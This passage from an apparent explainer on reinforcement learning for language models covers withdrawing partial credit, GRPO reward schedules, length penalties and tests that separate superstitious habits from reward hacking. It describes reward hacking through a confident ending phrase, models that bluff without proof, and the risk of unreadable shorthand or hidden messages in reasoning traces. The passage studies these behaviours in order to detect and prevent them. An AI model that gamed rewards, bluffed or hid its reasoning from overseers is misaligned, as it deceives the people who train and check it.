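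Outside the Nerdy personality, the habit of mentioning goblins resembles a superstition, because a goblin in an ordinary answer neither earned the Nerdy reward nor helped the user. But the habit began with a reward that did favor it, then spread through spillover and imitation. Skinner explained his pigeons' habits by food that happened to arrive at the right moment, without any reward that favored those habits.

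The same comparison could help explain o3's vocabulary. For each training problem, OpenAI could compare the rewards of rollouts with and without "marinade". If rollouts with the word consistently scored higher, the word would probably be useful, favored by a flawed grader, or associated with something else that earned reward. If they scored no higher and the word still became more common during reinforcement learning, superstition would be a much stronger explanation than it is now.

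## How can generous credit be withdrawn without leaving habits behind?

OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the personality whose reward had favored them was gone. Trainers who give credit for near misses usually plan to stop eventually, so it matters what happens to a habit once it is no longer rewarded.

### Extinction in animals

Animals usually give up behavior that is no longer rewarded. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a puppy that has learned not to jump up on people but starts again because nobody at home enforces the rule.

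Animals that earned food for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that earned it every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation is that the change is harder to notice. A single press without food clearly signals a change to a rat that was fed for every press, but if one press in four brought food at random, ten presses in a row would bring none about 6% of the time even before the food stopped. The pigeon that kept hopping long after Skinner stopped its food may be an extreme case, since it had always hopped many times between feedings.

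Animal trainers use this effect to make good behavior last. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* recommends training well past the point of success and then gradually withdrawing rewards. But the effect works against a trainer who wants an early approximation to disappear, because occasional credit should make it harder to eliminate.

### Why a model may keep a habit

Under GRPO, a rollout that receives no reward becomes less likely only if another rollout in its group did better. If a model answers 118 every time and the trainer withdraws the credit of 0.6, every reward drops to zero and every advantage stays at zero. A rat whose reward stopped would start to vary its behavior, but the model gets no training signal to change its answer.

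Withdrawing the credit does help when a group contains both correct answers and near misses. Suppose one rollout correctly answers 117, three answer 118 and four fail outright. With the credit, the average reward is 0.35 and each 118 scores 0.25 above it. Without the credit, the average is 0.125 and each 118 scores 0.125 below it, so the update discourages the near miss.

A useless phrase is harder to remove. When training stops favoring it, the average push on it falls to zero rather than turning negative, so only chance changes how common the phrase is. The drift formula also predicts no partial reinforcement effect. Two habits that are equally common when their credit stops should be equally likely to persist, regardless of how regularly each was credited before.

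The penalty for differing from the starting model can weaken a harmless habit, because the habit is one of the differences. This works only if the trainer compares against the model from before the generous phase. If the trainer compares against a later version that already has the habit, the penalty discourages the model from losing it.

Unrewarded behavior sometimes fades in practice. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a voice agent that could look things up while the user was still speaking. When the trainers left out the reward for acting early, the share of early lookups on one test fell from 100% to 21%. Putting the reward back raised it to 61%. Overall correctness was 80% either way, so the drift formula alone doesn't explain the fall. Waiting may have helped on some kinds of request and then spread to others.

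Long training on one reward can also leave a model producing few successes for a later reward to reinforce. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on mathematics and then on following instructions, or in the reverse order. The first stage changed which successes the model could still produce for the second verifier to reward. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in simpler agents. After researchers removed a setting that had made the agents avoid threats excessively, the agents kept taking the safe route. It earned enough reward that they never returned to places where they could have learned that the caution was unnecessary.

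Finally, a habit can return through training data. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model's score on questions in Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7 when later training used a different reward. The researchers then trained it to match the word probabilities of its earlier version, and within 20 steps its score rose to 47.1 without any reward for correct answers. This restored a useful skill, but a verbal tic could return in the same way, so trainers should check an earlier model's outputs for unwanted habits before training on them.

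### Switching to a strict reward on a timetable

The simplest way to withdraw partial credit is to switch to a strict reward after a fixed number of steps. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained for 768 steps under three schedules and tested on 403 programming problems.

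| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests passed for 256 steps, then strict | 40.6% | 57.8% |

The switch did no harm, but it had no clear benefit over using a strict reward from the start. It may have prevented a small loss of variety, since permanent partial credit did worst over 16 attempts. But the difference was two percentage points, or about eight problems, which could easily be chance.

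Partial credit did speed up early learning under GRPO, but much less under RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that when fully correct programs are scarce, GRPO's division amplifies the advantage of partly correct ones, as it did for the lone near miss worth 0.2.

The strict reward did well in that experiment because the model could already solve many of the problems. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder case, in which models had to plan trips using search tools. A plan succeeded only if it met every constraint the user had set and every commonsense constraint, such as not overlapping two journeys. The starting model with 8 billion parameters never succeeded, and the one with 32 billion succeeded 0.6% of the time.

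The most generous reward gave credit for the share of constraints met, with bonuses for meeting all constraints of one kind and for complete success. The middle reward kept only the bonuses, and the strict reward gave credit only for complete success. The smaller model was trained with these rewards for 100, 300 and 100 steps in turn. For the larger model, the generous reward ended after 50 steps. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

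| Reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Generous throughout | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Middle throughout | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Strict throughout | 0% | 44.3% |
| Generous, then middle, then strict | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The smaller model did worse when the trainers reduced the credit than when they left it in place. They may have reduced it too soon, since three of five runs collapsed when that model trained on the middle reward alone. For the larger model, the differences were not statistically significant.

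Permanent partial credit didn't keep this model's success rate low, either. The rate reached 56.4% in longer runs with the generous reward. The size of the credit probably helped. A plan that met every commonsense constraint and four fifths of the user's constraints earned 2.8 out of 5, so a plan that met all of them still earned nearly twice as much.

Withdrawing credit can also weaken skills that the trainer wants to keep. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), repairs that ran but didn't fully fix the bug earned half credit. When one branch of training switched to a strict reward, the share of its file edits that worked fell from 79.1% to 71.7%. The difference in correct repairs was much smaller, with the strict branch ending at 47.5% and a model trained with half credit at 48.0%.

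### Changing the reward when the model is ready

A better schedule would depend on what the model can do. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a rule for such a schedule and tests it on logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. When the statement doesn't follow, the model can earn a reward of r by saying so and giving a proof that a checker accepts. It can also bluff by claiming, without proof, that the statement does follow, which always earns b.

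If the checker accepts a share p of the model's proofs, an honest attempt earns pr on average. It beats the bluff when

pr/b > 1.

Training under the checker raises p, so a trainer can begin with a high r and cut it once the model's current p is large enough to satisfy the inequality at the lower rate. (Early in training the honest answer needs a larger margin, because the model is also learning from puzzles on which the bluff's answer is correct.)

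In one test, the starting model's proofs were valid 66% of the time (p). The intended reward made r 1.39 times b, so pr/b was only 0.92. In three runs that used this reward from the start, the share of honest answers on statements that didn't follow fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps. Another copy of the model was first trained for 200 steps with a reward for valid proofs only, which raised p to 77% and pr/b to 1.07. In three runs from that copy, the share of honest answers never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

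In an easier version of the puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a first phase that rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate. The model's proofs did not improve. After this credit ended, its honesty fell to 29% before ending at 83%, while a model whose first phase used the checker stayed above 88%. This suggests that real improvement during the generous phase prevented the dip. The evidence is thin because only one model per version of the puzzle was trained generously under the checker, and the models that went through a generous phase also trained for longer in total.

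These trainers gave generous credit to honest work, not to near misses. In the harder test they gave no reward for bluffs at first and added it later, the reverse of ordinary shaping. But their comparison also applies to partial credit. Suppose a model can stop at a near miss worth c, or try for full success worth 1 and earn nothing if it fails. Trying earns more on average only if its chance of success is above c. With a credit of 0.6, a model that would succeed half the time earns more by stopping, so the trainer should cut the credit below 0.5.

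The trainer should keep some credit for near misses until full successes are common enough to learn from. With groups of eight, half of all groups contain at least one success once the success rate reaches about 8%. A trainer could use a threshold like this, rather than a fixed number of steps, to decide when to remove the credit entirely.

### Criteria that follow the learner

Percentile schedules avoid this decision by ranking each response against the animal's own recent ones. The closest equivalent for language models is in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on questions whose answers another model grades against a list of criteria. For each question, the model wrote four answers after seeing the criteria and four without seeing them. A language model then made a criterion stricter if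 all eight answers met it, or relaxed it to accept partial progress if none did.

On its own, adjusting the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on one medical test from 41.9 to 46.3 but lowered its score on another from 49.9 to 48.7. Zhang and colleagues also added the adjustment to a combination of two methods for learning from answers written with the criteria in view. This raised the combination's score from 43.1 to 46.9 on the first test and from 51.0 to 52.8 on the second.

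A percentile schedule keeps the share of rewarded responses nearly constant, whereas this method reacts only when all the answers pass or all fail. With eight answers, it will often be wrong. If the model meets a criterion 90% of the time in both conditions, all eight answers will meet it 43% of the time. The method also depends on a language model to rewrite the criterion without changing its purpose, while a percentile schedule only requires ranking responses. But ranking requires a score that tracks real progress. If the score is flawed, responses would have to show more and more of the flaw to be rewarded under a percentile schedule.

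Other methods tighten the criteria on a schedule. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight. The earlier ones share the other half, so the first criterion's weight falls to one eighth once there are five. This reduces old credit without removing it, which protects earlier skills but also keeps rewarding any habits that satisfy the earlier criteria.

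*RARE* (2026) compares old and new criteria more cleanly. The researchers trained models to write video scripts. When they revised the criteria, they split training into two branches, one with the old criteria and one with the new. Both started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and used the same data in the same order. The branch with the new criteria led by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20, averaged over three kinds of video. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether the old habits would have faded.

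### Charging for length

Unlike withdrawing credit, adding a length penalty means that useless text lowers a response's reward. Excess length can be a severe problem. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained on professional questions wrote increasingly long responses, until between 35% and 96% of them reached the length limit. The researchers could not tell how much of the extra text was useful.

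When Clay and colleagues taught models the movie quote, their strict reward accepted any response that contained it. They added a length penalty because a model could have kept writing until the quote appeared. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and rises steadily to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. Neither experiment measured the effect of its penalty. The closest evidence comes from removing GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers, which made those answers much shorter without lowering accuracy.

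A penalty of this size should remove long padding more easily than odd words. Each token past 4,096 lowers the reward by about 0.00012, so 1,000 tokens of rambling lower it by 0.12, but a 20-token phrase lowers it by only 0.0024. If the model uses the phrase in half of its rollouts, groups have eight rollouts, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, then by the earlier formulas the penalty needs about 20,000 groups to outweigh the effect of luck. The phrase incurs no penalty in responses shorter than 4,096 tokens.

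The length penalty is much stronger when every rollout in a group is correct. Only length then affects the reward, and GRPO magnifies even small differences by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A trainer who wants to remove a tic might start with problems that the model reliably solves.

The main objection to a length penalty is that a model may compress its reasoning into a shorthand that people can't read, because using fewer tokens would earn more reward than writing plain English. The model could also stop writing out its reasoning on tasks it can do without it, such as the loan decisions, and leave no record of what it had learned to consider. On the other hand, a long trace has more room for a hidden message. Trainers who use a length penalty should therefore check that people can still follow the reasoning, as well as that the answers are still correct.

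### Testing a suspected superstition

Before penalizing a strange habit, a trainer should find out what it does. The trainer can collect rollouts that contain the habit, stop each one where the habit begins, and let the model continue many times with and without it. Replacing the habit with an ordinary phrase of the same length shows whether the model just needs more tokens. The trainer then compares the training reward with true success, measured by a more reliable check than the one used in training.

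Suppose a model trained on counting problems gets 1 for a correct answer and 0.6 for an answer that counts something twice. It has learned to write the word "lantern", to end with "This is certainly correct", and to check for double counting.

| Habit (invented data) | Reward with it | Reward without it | True success with it | True success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lantern" | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% | 50% |
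| "This is certainly correct" | 0.74 | 0.62 | 50% | 50% |
| Checking for double counting | 0.62 | 0.56 | 50% | 35% |

"Lantern" changes neither column, so it could be a superstition. The confident ending raises the reward without raising true success, which makes it reward hacking. The check for double counting is useful. Without it, true success falls by 15 points, but the reward falls by only 0.06 because the extra mistakes still earn partial credit. A trainer who looked only at the reward would underestimate how useful the check is.

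How small a change the test can detect depends on the sample size. With 1,000 continuations of each kind, the difference in the rate of true success is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Reducing that to one point takes about 20,000 of each.

The next step is to repeat the training, because one run can mislead. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to find a minimal set of features. After reinforcement learning, it used all 30 of its allowed checks every time, but its accuracy on new problems rose only from 53% to 56%. In a second run with the same reward, starting from a separately trained copy of the model, accuracy fell to 6%.

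The trainer should start all the runs from one checkpoint, taken before the habit spread, and vary the random seed. One set of runs uses the generous reward, and a second uses a strict reward from an accurate verifier. In a third set, the trainer shuffles the generous rewards within each group, so the group's rewards stay the same overall but no longer depend on what each rollout did.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used a similar control, borrowed from animal research. Two copies of a small model received the same rewards in a button game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned new tasks faster, by 4.0 points on average. The other learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards in the game, so a history of unrelated rewards did little lasting harm. In a second experiment, Schulz trained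 both copies on identical answers, and the copy whose rewards depended on the answers still learned faster afterward.

Here is how the invented example might continue, with ten runs of each kind.

| Habit (invented data) | Generous runs where it spread | Strict runs where it spread | Shuffled runs where it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lantern" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "This is certainly correct" | 10 | 1 | 1 |
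| Checking for double counting | 8 | 10 | 1 |

"Lantern" spreads about equally often under all three rewards, as expected of a superstition, and the other runs may pick up different odd words. If "lantern" had spread in nearly every run, including the shuffled ones, a bias in the update or a tendency from pre-training would explain it better. If it had spread only in the generous runs, the trainer would need to look for something in the generous reward that favored it.

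The trainer should also repeat the first test at the checkpoint where "lantern" began to spread. The word may have helped the model or exploited a flaw in the grader then, and become useless later. If so, it is a leftover from useful behavior or reward hacking, not a superstition.
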